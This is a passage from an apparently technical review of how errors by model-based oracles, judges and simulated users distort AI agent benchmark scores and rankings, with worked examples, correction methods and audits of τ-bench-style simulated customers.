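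Simple remedies have had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues warned their agents that search results might be unreliable, but this brought only modest gains. They also tried accepting a result only when repeated searches agreed. This helped Qwen2.5-7B but made Llama-3.1-8B worse, probably because an agent that rejects the evidence has to rely on what it already knows. An agent solving a situation puzzle has almost no such knowledge. The agents often expressed uncertainty but kept following the misleading evidence, so cautious wording in an agent's reasoning doesn't mean it has discounted a reply.

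The stronger objection is that if the instructions state that the oracle is truthful, the agent is right to believe it, and a failure caused by a flipped answer is the test's fault. In a benchmark meant to measure how well agents detect errors, the instructions should state that some answers may be wrong, as they do in *BrainKing*. A program should choose which answers are wrong, so that researchers know where each error occurred.

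Contradictory replies give even a trusting agent a reason to suspect an error. The agent in "The Last Rose" could only explain the conflict away. Benchmarks could improve on this by letting agents report such replies without losing a round.

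## How oracle errors change scores and rankings

A benchmark score is an average over many episodes, so wrong oracle answers that spoil single episodes also lower the score. If these errors removed the same share of every agent's successes, the ranking would stay the same. The ranking can go wrong when they remove a larger share from some agents than from others. The most direct way to check for such a difference is to rerun the same agents with another oracle.

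### Replacing the judge

For three of their tasks, Yue and colleagues changed the judge model but kept the same agents, problems and 20 rounds. They report that absolute scores on the 46 situation puzzles changed, but that weaker agents "rarely" overtook stronger ones.

With only 46 puzzles, much of the ranking was uncertain before anyone changed the judge. In the main results, Gemini-3-flash solved 14 puzzles, GPT-5-mini eight and DeepSeek-v3.2 seven. A single wrong reply could have tied GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-v3.2. The Wilson intervals for Gemini-3-flash (19–45%) and GPT-5-mini (9–31%) also overlap. Trying more judges doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because every judge works with the same puzzles.

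In the mathematics task, the agent asks whether intermediate claims are true, and the judge answers from a reference solution. Three agents worked on 52 problems with several judges:

| Agent | Lowest score | Highest score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-flash | 59.6% | 69.2% | 31–36 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 34.6% | 48.1% | 18–25 |
| Kimi-k2 | 32.7% | 38.5% | 17–20 |

Gemini led under every judge, since its worst result was six problems better than DeepSeek's best. The order of DeepSeek and Kimi is much less certain. With Grok-4.1-fast as the judge, DeepSeek solved 25 problems and Kimi solved 18. With another judge, DeepSeek solved only 18 and Kimi must have solved between 17 and 20, so DeepSeek was at most one problem ahead and may have been two behind.

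The test also left out the closest comparisons, because Grok-4.1-fast, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-max did not take part as agents when the judge changed. In the main mathematics results, Grok solved 40 problems and GPT-5-mini 38, while Qwen3-max was one problem behind DeepSeek. Grok's absence matters most because it was both the top agent and the judge in those results, and a model might understand its own questions better than those of other models. There is no sign of a general advantage, since Grok did worse than Gemini and GPT-5-mini on the situation puzzles, but only a test with Grok as the agent and another model as the judge could settle whether judging its own questions helped it.

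The largest changes came in the web-design task:

| Agent | Judge: qwen-vl-max | Judge: gemini-2.5-flash |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 58.06 | 42.20 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 57.22 | 31.28 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54.50 | 30.84 |
| Qwen3-max | 52.64 | 30.40 |

The agents rank in the same order in both columns, but the gaps between their scores differ. Grok is 0.84 points behind GPT-5-mini in the first column and almost 11 behind in the second. The last three agents are within 0.88 points of each other in the second column. The qwen-vl-max scores in Yue and colleagues' main results differ from those in the first column by 0.1 to 1.3 points, so an ordinary rerun might reorder these three agents.

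It is also unclear how much of Grok's 26-point drop came from the answers. The team replaced both the model that writes the opening description and the model that answers questions and grades the final page. The new description may have been vaguer, the answers worse or the grading stricter. In the other two tasks, the judge that answers questions also rules on the solutions. So none of the three tests isolates the oracle's effect. That would require changing only the model that answers questions, with the description and the grader kept fixed.

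Yue and colleagues conclude that a single judge is good enough for comparing models. Their results support this for large gaps between models, such as Gemini's lead in mathematics, but not for models that rank next to each other.

### How a ranking can reverse

Even if the order stayed the same under every available judge, it could still be wrong, because the judges may share a weakness. Suppose agent A asks 12 plain questions per puzzle and agent B asks 12 subtle ones. With a perfect oracle, A would solve 60% of the puzzles and B 70%. The actual oracle gets 2% of the plain questions and 10% of the subtle ones wrong. If errors are independent and any error makes the agent fail, the expected scores are

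$$0.60 \times 0.98^{12} \approx 47\% \quad \text{for A}, \qquad 0.70 \times 0.90^{12} \approx 20\% \quad \text{for B}.$$

The better agent now appears to be less than half as good as the other. The table compares this oracle with some others:

| Errors on plain questions | Errors on subtle questions | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 60% | 70% |
| 1% | 5% | 53% | 38% |
| 2% | 10% | 47% | 20% |
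| 2% | 2% | 47% | 55% |
| 10% | 10% | 17% | 20% |

In the last two rows, the oracle errs equally often on both kinds of question. The scores fall, steeply in the last row, but B stays ahead. In the second and third rows, A leads. An evaluator who tried only the oracles in those two rows would see A ahead both times and might conclude that the ranking was sound.

The ranking can reverse even without the extreme assumption that every error is fatal. With error rates of 2% and 10%, A overtakes B once about 16% of errors are fatal. These rates are realistic, since GPT-5 with code got 2.0% of the simple Battleship questions wrong and 11.8% of the others.

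Nobody appears to have measured such a reversal with an actual oracle, but there is evidence from graders. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of web agents in which three graders recognised 84–88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18–48% among the longest runs. An agent that works in many small steps would therefore get less credit for the same successes. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), grader accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%, and this variation moved agents by up to 13 places in the ranking.

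Ameur and colleagues also state when a reversal happens. Let $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ be the true success rates of two agents, with $\theta_a > \theta_b$, and let $B_a$ and $B_b$ be the amounts by which their measured scores are too high or too low. The order reverses if

$$B_b - B_a > \theta_a - \theta_b.$$

In the example, the oracle lowers the better agent's score by 50 points and the other's by 13. This difference of 37 points is much larger than the true gap of 10, so the ranking reverses. If two agents were really two points apart, a difference of three points would be enough to reverse their ranking.

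### When one model asks and answers

In TurtleSoup-Bench, the oracle changes with the agent because each model answers its own questions. Zhou and colleagues chose this design to test a model's reasoning and comprehension together. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 58.8 out of 100 and Qwen3-32B scored 48.1. Claude may have asked better questions, given better answers or both, but there is no way to tell which from the results. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low scores to both the questioning and the answering.

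Pairing each of the six agents with each of the six oracles would separate the agent's effect on scores from the oracle's, but it would require 36 combinations. Using one well-tested oracle for all six agents would require no more runs than the original design and would make the agents' scores comparable, except for oracle errors that depend on the questions each agent asks.

The same problem affects the comparison between languages. Nearly all the models did worse on the English puzzles than on the Chinese ones, and DeepSeek-R1's average score fell by almost 40%. Zhou and colleagues point to cultural details and meaning lost in translation. But the oracle also worked in English, and the TurtleBench models' accuracy in judging guesses varied with the language. Some of the drop may therefore come from worse answers by the oracle.

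The reported gap to human players is even harder to interpret. Four experienced players attempted all 400 Chinese puzzles, and the same automatic grader scored their final stories. The players averaged between 67.9 and 75.1 on the six types of puzzle, and Zhou and colleagues put the best model about 13 points behind. The researchers describe the players, the logs and the grading but don't specify who or what answered the players' questions. If a person answered, the players probably had a better oracle than the models did, and the gap overstates the difference in reasoning. If a language model answered, the fairest comparison is with agents that used the same one.

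The comparison with humans also depends on whether the human players saw the key-clue mark. The mark raised DeepSeek-R1's score by about 10 points, nearly as much as the gap between the best model and the humans. If the players had no mark, the gap understates their advantage. A few of them could settle this by attempting new puzzles with the same oracle and marks as the agents.

### Replies as a search or training signal

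Some methods also use the oracle's replies as training data or to choose which questions to ask. AR-Bench tests tree-of-thought search, in which the agent writes three candidate questions per round and a fixed rule selects one. For situation puzzles, the rule ranks questions answered "yes" first, then "no", then "unknown".

Suppose the three candidate questions in the letter puzzle are whether anyone helped the man disappear, whether somebody forged the letter, and whether he had died before the burial. The correct answers are yes, no and no, so the rule selects the first question. If the oracle wrongly answers "unknown" to it, that question drops from first place to last, and the search continues with one of the other two. An oracle that often answers "unknown" to subtle questions will steer the search towards plain ones.

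The rule has a weakness even with a perfect oracle. "Did the family receive a letter?" is certain to get a "yes" and reveals nothing, while a "no" to a question whose answer is uncertain can rule out half of the explanations. This weakness may explain the results better than oracle errors do, since AR-Bench's oracle was about 96% accurate. In Guessing Numbers, where feedback is exact, search raised Llama-3.1-70B's success rate from 8% to 14%. With search, the same model's score on situation puzzles fell from 54 to 52, although adding a few worked examples to its instructions raised it to 67. Zhou and colleagues blame unreliable selection rules and poor candidate questions.

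The team also used the search to produce training data, including more than 45,000 examples for situation puzzles. One training method, direct preference optimisation, taught the model to favour the preferred questions over the rejected ones. The other, supervised fine-tuning, used only the preferred questions. Both made the agents worse at situation puzzles:

| Agent | Before training | Preference training | Supervised fine-tuning |
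|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43 | 40 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54 | 47 | 50 |

The share of key questions that the smaller model settled fell from 28.6% to about 15% with either method. These experiments don't show how much oracle errors contributed to this drop, because the team didn't repeat the training with corrected replies. But a bias in training data does more lasting harm than one in a single test, because an agent that has learned to avoid questions the oracle answers with "unknown" will keep avoiding them after the oracle is replaced with a better one.

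Which errors matter most depends on how training uses them. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* compared equally accurate graders, and the results suggested that accepting failed runs harms training more than rejecting successful ones. *HiPRAG* (2025), which rewards a search agent for individual steps, found that the worst errors were failures to notice that the agent should have searched, which led the agent to stop too early. Mistakes about whether a search was redundant rarely changed the final answer, because the agent had the same information either way. By analogy, a wrong "unknown" about the man's left hand would do little harm in training, while one about his helpers could teach the agent to stop asking about accomplices.

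### Correcting the scores of graders

Statisticians can correct a score if they know how often the measuring instrument is wrong, and recent work applies this to language models as graders. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, start from two numbers. The grader accepts a correct solution with probability $q_1$ and rejects a wrong one with probability $q_0$. If the agent's true success rate is $\theta$, the grader accepts a share

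$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

of its solutions. Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

For example, if a grader with $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$ accepts half of an agent's solutions, the implied true success rate is $0.2/0.6$, or 33%. Evaluators estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$ from solutions that people have also graded. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in these estimates.

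The correction assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for the agent under test as for the solutions that people graded. If they differ, the correction can make a comparison less accurate. Suppose an old and a new version of an agent both solve 50% of tasks, and the grader accepts 90% of each version's correct solutions. It also accepts 30% of the old version's failures but 40% of the new version's, perhaps because the new version's failures look more convincing. The raw scores are 60% and 65%, a false improvement of 5 points. Correcting both with the old version's error rates gives 50% and 58%, which increases the false improvement to 8 points.

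Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found the same effect in real data from 20 pairs of coding agents, using test results as the reference. Reusing the old version's error rates increased the error of the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. The graders also accepted a larger share of failed solutions when the agent was more capable. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a case where the correction greatly enlarges an error. On a set of biology questions, one model was 4.8 points better than another. Two graders scored it 11.5 and 12.7 points behind, and correction with shared error rates widened those gaps to 22 and 33 points.

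Random audits avoid this assumption. People grade a random sample of each agent's solutions. In the simplest version, evaluators take the model's average grade over all of an agent's solutions and add the average of the human grade minus the model grade in the sample. Ameur and colleagues tested a more efficient version on four agents in a partly simulated benchmark. Correction with one pair of error rates was off by up to 24.5 points and never recovered the full ranking in 250 attempts. With random audits, the average error stayed below 0.3 points for every agent.

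### Why a grader's formula doesn't fit an oracle

A grader scores an episode after it ends, so evaluators can replace the grader without running the agent again. *Same Executions, Different Gaps* (2026) used one model to grade the same saved runs of web agents under two definitions of success, and the gap between the agents changed. In *LazyMem* (2026), three annotators rechecked every grade given to 13 memory methods, and the two leading methods stayed in front.

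An oracle's mistake changes the episode. Let $Y_i(o)$ be 1 if the agent solves puzzle $i$ with oracle $o$, and 0 otherwise. A benchmark with a model-based oracle records $Y_i(\text{model})$, while readers want to know $Y_i(\text{perfect})$. If a flipped answer leads the agent to write about a murder that never happened, the solution is wrong, and a careful human grader will mark it wrong. Correcting for grading errors won't fix the score in this case, because the grade is correct.

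The oracle's confusion matrix doesn't fill the gap either, because it doesn't show how errors affect the outcome of an episode. With the same matrix and an error rate of 2% over 12 questions, agent A from the earlier example would score 47% if every error made the episode fail and 58% if only one in six did. Fiedler's analysis also excludes dependent test inputs and adaptive data collection, and an episode involves both because each question follows from earlier replies.

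### Corrections that can work for oracles

Evaluators who know an oracle's error rate can still use it to estimate the score an agent would get from an error-free oracle. They use a program to corrupt some of the replies, measure how much the score falls, and extrapolate back to zero errors. In the example, raising the error rate in replies to agent A from 2% to 4% lowers its score from 47% to 37%, a loss of about 22%. The first 2% of errors should have lowered the score by the same proportion, so dividing 47% by 0.78 gives the true score of 60%. This assumes that the artificial errors resemble the natural ones. Corrupting replies at random will underestimate the damage if the real oracle errs mostly on decisive questions, or if its errors support each other.

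Another way to estimate an agent's true success rate is to have annotators check every reply in a sample of episodes and count only the episodes without oracle errors. This needs no new runs, but the estimate is reliable only if those episodes are as difficult as the rest. Suppose half the puzzles are easy, the agent solves 90% of them, and the oracle makes no mistakes on them. The other half are hard, and the agent would solve 50% of them with a perfect oracle, but the oracle makes an error in 80% of these episodes. The true success rate is 70%, but the rate among episodes without errors is 83%, because most of those puzzles are easy. Checking replies is better suited to finding which agents receive the most wrong answers.

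Replaying episodes comes closer to measuring how oracle errors affect scores. In a partial form of replay, Zhou and colleagues gave several models the same recorded AR-Bench conversations and asked only for the final solution. With conversations from Llama-3.1-70B, scores on situation puzzles ranged from 34 for Llama-3.1-8B to 50 for GPT-4o. The oracle can't have caused these differences, since every model saw the same replies. Evaluators could correct the wrong replies in such a record and test whether the agent then finds the solution. But this assumes that the agent would have asked the same questions after the corrected replies, which is implausible when a correction flips the answer to whether the man faked his death.

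A full replay instead restarts the episode at the first wrong reply, with that reply corrected, and lets the agent continue. The agent's remaining questions are new, so a person or a more reliable oracle has to answer them. Evaluators should also restart the episode with the wrong reply left in place. Without this control, they would attribute some successes to the correction when they came from chance variation between runs.

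The audit method also works if people act as the oracle, not just as the grader. Suppose an agent solves 20% of 1,000 puzzles with a model-based oracle. It then replays 100 of them, chosen at random, with a person answering. It solves 45 of these with the person and 21 with the model. Its estimated score with a perfect oracle is then 20% + (45% − 21%) = 44%. This assumes only that the person answers correctly and that the sample is random. The model's errors can affect agents differently, as long as each agent has its own sample.

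The drawback is that people need about 33 hours per agent to answer the questions in the 100 episodes, at 20 questions per episode and a minute per answer. If switching oracles changes the outcome of 32 of the 100 puzzles, the estimate has a margin of about ±10 points, no better than the average of the 100 human-answered episodes alone. If it changes only nine, the margin shrinks to about ±6. Adding episodes with a model-based oracle is therefore worthwhile only when that oracle is already fairly good. Li found a similarly small benefit for graders. With 80 labelled tasks, adding a model's verdicts narrowed the interval for a comparison between two agents by only 5%.

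Averaging over several oracles, which Yue and colleagues suggest for future versions of their benchmark, is much cheaper. It reduces the influence of any one model's peculiarities, but errors cancel only if some raise the score and others lower it. Wrong answers to an agent's questions mostly lower it, so the average will usually be too low as well. Majority voting on each reply can also leave agents in the wrong order. In the example with agents A and B, three independent votes would reduce the error rates from 2% and 10% to about 0.1% and 2.8%, but the scores would be 59% and 50%, still in the wrong order. Ameur and colleagues warn that repeated calls to a grader can increase its bias as well as reduce it.

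When no correction is practical, evaluators can at least publish the range of scores from different judges. For the mathematics task, this means reporting 34.6–48.1% for DeepSeek instead of 48.1% alone, the top of its range. Ameur and colleagues propose doing the same for ranks. An agent ranks above another only if its whole interval is higher, and agents with overlapping intervals share a range of ranks. This rule puts Gemini first among the three agents in the judge test, while DeepSeek and Kimi share ranks 2–3. These intervals reflect only the choice of judge. Including the uncertainty from having just 52 problems would widen them, but they still wouldn't account for an error that all the judges share.

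## What benchmarks with simulated users show about faulty answerers

Puzzle oracles answer in a word or two, but many benchmarks for practical assistants use a simulated user that writes whole messages, as a customer would. Researchers have audited these simulated users, swapped one for another and compared them with real people. Much of what they found also applies to yes/no oracles.

### What a simulated user can do that an oracle can't

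Most of these studies use τ-bench, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2024, or one of its successors. The agent works for a company such as a shop or an airline, must follow the company's policy, and has tools for looking up and changing records. The simulated user gets a private script with a goal, a list of what the customer knows and doesn't know, and sometimes a persona (a short description of the customer's character). In most tasks, a program then checks whether the records ended up in the right state.

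*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) includes the script of a customer called Ivan Hernandez. He wants to know when his order will arrive. If it hasn't shipped, he wants to cancel the air purifier in it. If that is impossible, he wants to cancel the whole order, but only if the refund goes to a gift card. He knows his zip code but has forgotten his email address.

A yes/no oracle in this role could only confirm or deny what the agent suggests. A simulated user can also volunteer facts, withhold them, invent them, change its mind and end the conversation. The faults in this table are invented, but all of them are possible with this script:

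| Fault | What the simulated user writes | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | Name, zip code and all fallback wishes in the first message | The agent has nothing left to ask |
| Withholds | "I don't know my zip code" | The agent can't verify his identity |
| Invents | A made-up email address | The agent searches for it and finds nobody |
| Abandons the goal | "A refund to my credit card is fine" | The agent cancels an order that should stay |
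| Stops early | Confirms the cancellation and ends the chat | The agent never gets to carry it out |

The credit-card reply is wrong only because this customer wouldn't agree to it. It contains no false statement about the order or the customer's records, and a confusion matrix for yes, no and unknown answers has no cell for this kind of error.

### InteractComp: a user limited to three replies

*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lies between the two designs because its simulated user is a yes/no oracle. It has 210 search questions that each fit both an obscure target and a popular alternative. One describes a team sport in which players take turns hitting a very fast projectile while the other side tries to stop it in the air. The answer is Hornussen, a Swiss sport, and the popular alternative is baseball. A hidden text contains the details that distinguish the two: Hornussen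 players hit a plastic puck with a long wooden rod, and the defenders block it with boards on a fan-shaped field about 300 metres long.

The agent can search the web, ask the user a question or submit its answer. The user, played by GPT-4o, must reply with exactly one of "yes", "no" and "i don't know". Its instructions tell it to treat the hidden text as the entire truth:

- Yes: the text clearly states that the proposition is correct.
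- No: the text contradicts the proposition, for example by giving an incompatible attribute.
- I don't know: the text neither confirms nor denies it.

The instructions also forbid outside knowledge, analogies and "multi-hop guesses", and tell the model to compare the relevant words directly. This open-world reading is stricter than the one in TurtleSoup-Bench, which allows necessary inferences. If the agent asks whether the projectile is a ball, the reply should be "no", because the text describes a puck. If it asks whether the sport is Swiss, the reply should be "i don't know", because the text doesn't name a country. The agent's instructions list the three replies but don't explain how strictly the user applies them. An agent whose leading guess is Hornussen may therefore wrongly treat "i don't know" as evidence against it.

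Deng and colleagues gave the simulated user the same questions and texts three times and found that its replies were stable. This tests consistency but not accuracy, and they report no comparison with human labels.

In the standard set-up, wrong replies had few chances to do harm because the agents asked so few questions. GPT-5, the best of 17 models from 2024 and 2025, scored 13.7%. On a sample of 50 benchmark questions, it asked fewer than two questions of its own on average, even with 20 rounds available. When the program forced it to ask at least eight, its accuracy on the sample rose from 20% to 40%. With the whole hidden text in its prompt, it scored 67.9% on a larger set. It may have scored lower when it had to ask for the information because it didn't think of the right questions or because it got wrong replies. Only a check of the replies could separate these two causes.

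### A user with a list of permitted answers

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) lets the simulated user write freely but limits the facts it may give. It changes tasks in simulated apps for email, shopping and music so that the agent lacks something only the user can supply. In one task, the agent has to attach a workout note to an email, but there are two such notes. The user's script contains the question "Which note should I attach?" and the answer, which is the note about motivation.

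The model playing the user first works out privately which question on its list matches the agent's message, then gives the listed answer in its own words. If no question matches, it tells the agent to find out or decide for itself, ask something else or give more details.

Chen and colleagues read 312 replies from GPT-5.5 in this role and judged four incorrect, an error rate of 1.3% (95% interval about 0.5% to 3.2%). These tasks needed only about one reply each, but if a puzzle oracle had the same error rate and its errors were independent, about 23% of 20-question episodes would contain at least one wrong answer.

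### Critical and benign errors

A conversation can fail for reasons that can be mistaken for errors by the simulated user. Barres and colleagues separate three sources of unreliability: implementation errors, such as a bug in a tool; task errors, such as a script that allows several outcomes when the grader accepts only one; and errors by the simulated user. They tested the code and revised the tasks first, so that they wouldn't blame the user for other faults.

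They then audited conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the user and the agent. Two annotators reviewed each conversation, checking whether each user message followed the general rules and the script, used the user's tools correctly and continued the conversation naturally. An error was critical if it made the task impossible to complete and benign otherwise.

| Domain | Conversations | Critical errors | Benign errors | Total |
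|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13 (13%) | 34 (34%) | 47 (47%) |
| Retail | 50 | 6 (12%) | 14 (28%) | 20 (40%) |
| Telecom | 50 | 3 (6%) | 5 (10%) | 8 (16%) |

In retail, 11 of the 20 errors broke rules about the structure of the conversation, such as sending a message and using a tool in the same turn. These were mostly harmless. The critical errors came mainly from simulated users that stopped too early or left out a condition. In one case, the user confirmed a change to an order and ended the chat in the same message, so the agent couldn't make the change.

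In the telecom tasks, the user has a simulated phone. When the agent asks whether airplane mode is on, the simulated user calls a tool and reads the answer from the phone's status, much as the Spotter in Battleship gets its answer from code. Barres and colleagues credit this design for the lower error rate. The fall in total errors from 40% to 16% is fairly clear, but with 50 conversations per domain, the critical rates of 12% and 6% could easily differ by chance. The domains also have different tasks, so the phone may not explain the whole improvement. In all eight telecom errors, the user ended the chat as "transferred" before the agent had transferred it.

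Under these two categories, an error that makes the task easier counts as benign, even if it inflates the score, because it doesn't prevent the agent from completing the task. An audit that uses these definitions can therefore estimate how many failures the simulated user's errors caused, but not how many successes.

Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, used the same categories for a banking benchmark. Scripted rules fix the simulated user's behaviour at important points. For example, if the agent freezes all three of the user's debit cards, the user reveals that one has turned up in a jacket pocket. GPT-5.2 writes the rest. Two annotators with customer service experience labelled every user message in 194 conversations, two for each of the 97 tasks, and found critical errors in four conversations, or about 2%. The best agent solved 25.5% of the tasks. If the four errors are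 typical, removing them could raise a score by about two percentage points at most, so the simulated user's errors account for very few of the agents' failures.

*VitaBench* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025), which covers food delivery, restaurant and travel tasks, rated its simulated user on a scale instead of counting errors. Two annotators assessed 100 conversations for adherence to the script, invented facts and relevance, and the average score was 9.48 out of 10. When the agent asked about something the script didn't contain, the user replied "I don't know".

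An average of 9.48 could mean that nearly every conversation had a tiny flaw or that a few were badly wrong. Changing "cannot eat spicy" to "prefer non-spicy food" turns a requirement into a preference, so an agent might choose a spicy dish, but the team treats the change as natural variation. Of 76 requirements that one agent failed to meet, the team attributed seven (9.2%) to errors by the simulated user. This is consistent with the high rating, because one would expect to find user errors among failed requirements.

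### UserProxyBench: one agent and seven users

Audits of this kind look at one simulated user per benchmark. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept the agent fixed and changed the user. GPT-5.5 was the agent in 375 telecom, airline, retail and banking tasks from the τ-bench family. Seven models took turns as the user, with one run per task.

To score the users separately from the agent, they had Claude Opus 4.8 turn each script and the general rules into a checklist of about six criteria. Every criterion had to quote the passage it was based on and concern only the user's behaviour. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed the checklists, and Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations without knowing which model had played the user. If $c_{ij}$ is the $j$-th of the $m$ criteria that apply to episode $i$, the User Fidelity Score over $N$ episodes is

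$$\text{UFS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\{c_{ij}\text{ passes}\}.$$

The product is 1 only if every criterion passes, so a single fault fails the whole episode. The table shows each user's fidelity next to the agent's mean reward, which is the average of its success rates in the four domains:

| Simulated user | Agent's mean reward | User fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | .796 | .864 |
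| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .784 | .778 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | .779 | .612 |
| Gemma-31B | .737 | .845 |
| Gemma-26B | .720 | .759 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | .720 | .752 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | .644 | .599 |

The same agent's mean reward ranged from .644 to .796 depending on the simulated user. Without GPT-5.4-mini, the range would be half as wide, from .720 to .796. The user's effect was largest in retail, where success ranged from 58.8% to 88.6%, and smallest in banking, where the agent failed most tasks with every user. Each task was run only once, so some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance.

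An agent can earn a high reward even with a faulty simulated user. The agent scored higher with Qwen3.6-35B as the user than with Gemma-31B, although Qwen broke its instructions far more often. Of the episodes in which the agent succeeded, 24.4% failed the fidelity test. An evaluator who looks for user errors only in failed conversations would miss all of these.

### Why early disclosure barely changed the reward

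The most common fault was giving the agent information before it asked. In one telecom episode, Qwen3.6-35B, playing the user, gave its name and phone number in its opening message, although the rules require the user to wait until asked. Jain and Sandhu counted 480 failures of this kind and 134 in which the user departed from its goal, for instance by stopping too soon or accepting an outcome the script doesn't allow.

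They then compared the agent's success rate with and without each fault, separately for every combination of user and domain that had enough episodes. The success rate was .52 lower on average when the user departed from the goal. It was only .04 lower on average when the user disclosed information early, and in more than half of the combinations the agent did better with this fault than without it.

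The reward explains most of this contrast. The grader checks the result, such as whether the phone works or the right order has been cancelled. A phone number is just as useful if the user volunteers it, and a capable agent would usually have asked for it anyway. But if the user accepts the wrong refund or leaves before the agent can act, the result is wrong.

Both figures are associations, and the one for goal departures may overstate the damage. A user may give up because the agent is making no progress, so that the agent's failure causes the user's fault. Measuring the effect properly would require inserting the fault into some conversations at random, as Wang and Mahjoubfar did with flipped answers in *AMIGO*.

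In successful episodes, a user that disclosed information too early did reduce the agent's work, by an average of 1.06 tool calls and 0.26 questions. If developers trained an agent on such conversations, it would receive the full reward for gathering less information. Jain and Sandhu didn't train an agent, so they didn't test whether it would learn to ask less.

The fidelity score combines largely unrelated faults. When Jain and Sandhu left out the criteria on disclosure, Qwen3.6-35B rose from sixth place to third, and Gemma-26B fell from fourth to last. Gemma-26B was patient about disclosing information but sometimes made things up. In one episode, it told the agent it was turning off airplane mode but never used the tool, so the phone stayed in airplane mode.

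The model that graded the users also missed faults. In telecom, a program can check whether the user carried out the actions that the solution requires. Of 658 conversations, 54 lacked such an action, and in 23 of these the grading model had marked every criterion as met. The program's findings would have changed the telecom scores by .009 to .070, depending on the user, but not the ranking. One author checked a small sample of criteria and judgements by hand, so the human validation is limited.

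### Comparisons with people

A simulated user can pass every criterion and still behave unlike a real customer. In two studies, people played the customer using τ-bench scripts.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people for 165 airline and retail tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as the user, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations.

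The simulated users made the agent's work easier. They tended to give names, order numbers and dates at once, where a person might write only that they need help with a return. They were also more polite and complained less when something went wrong. GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. Four models trained to imitate people or play characters were no better. The agent succeeded less often with them than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' poor grasp of complicated scripts.

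The other study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), first varied the simulated user with GPT-4o as the agent. On 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. The researchers then chose 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty and gave them to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They based the difficulty levels on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user.

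With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to the 50% that the six levels average by design. But it succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated user, and with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs. Some of this mismatch would have appeared even if the simulated user had been run again. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time has a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row, so a few of the "impossible" tasks were probably just hard. Rerunning the simulated user on the same 18 tasks would show how much of the gap comes from choosing tasks by their earlier results.

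Simulated users also have no single human standard to match. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of American participants who spoke Standard American English but 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the gap was almost 19 points. An evaluation with one simulated user doesn't reveal such differences.

### Truthfulness and realism

These comparisons concern realism (how closely the answerer resembles a person), not truthfulness (how well its answers agree with the hidden truth). A simulated customer who recites every order number correctly in the first message is truthful but unrealistic, since a real customer might misremember one.

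The two aims can conflict. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. The person playing the customer was the main cause of failure in 62.2% of the human conversations, while the simulated user was the main cause in 40.0% of the simulated ones. People misunderstood the instructions or followed only part of them. A simulated user that imitated people perfectly would make such mistakes too, so it would score worse in an audit against the script.

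When a simulated user follows a script, "truthful" can mean true to the facts or true to the script. In one *AppWorld-UL* task, the user asks the agent to return everything from the last 32 orders, although there are far fewer. When the agent points this out, the user corrects the number to four. The first message is false but follows the script, because the task tests whether the agent notices the error. An auditor therefore has to compare the user's messages with the script, and a benchmark has to mark deliberate falsehoods so they aren't counted as faults.

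Making a simulated user more lifelike also takes more than adding a persona. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-5-mini based on their findings about people and tried it on 50 tasks. Some habits became more like those of people, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the agent's success rates moved further from those with human users.

### Why audits find few errors when swaps change the score

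The audits of *τ-Knowledge* and *AppWorld-UL* found serious errors in about 1–2% of the conversations or replies, yet changing the user moved the agent's score by 9 points in one study and 15 in another. These results are compatible because the audits measured how often serious errors occurred, while the score changes measured how much the agent's result depended on the user.

An audit covers the simulated user that the benchmark's designers chose, usually after they had adjusted its prompt and the tasks to work together. A swap brings in models that nobody has tuned for the benchmark, and some are worse. GPT-5.4-mini alone accounts for half of the range in *UserProxyBench*.

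Auditors also differ in what they count as an error. Annotators working with Barres and colleagues found errors in 16% of telecom conversations, and every error was an early ending. Jain and Sandhu applied detailed checklists to the same kind of tasks, and between 22% and 75% of conversations failed, depending on the simulated user. The models were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a checklist that covers early disclosure will find faults that a search for blocked tasks misses.

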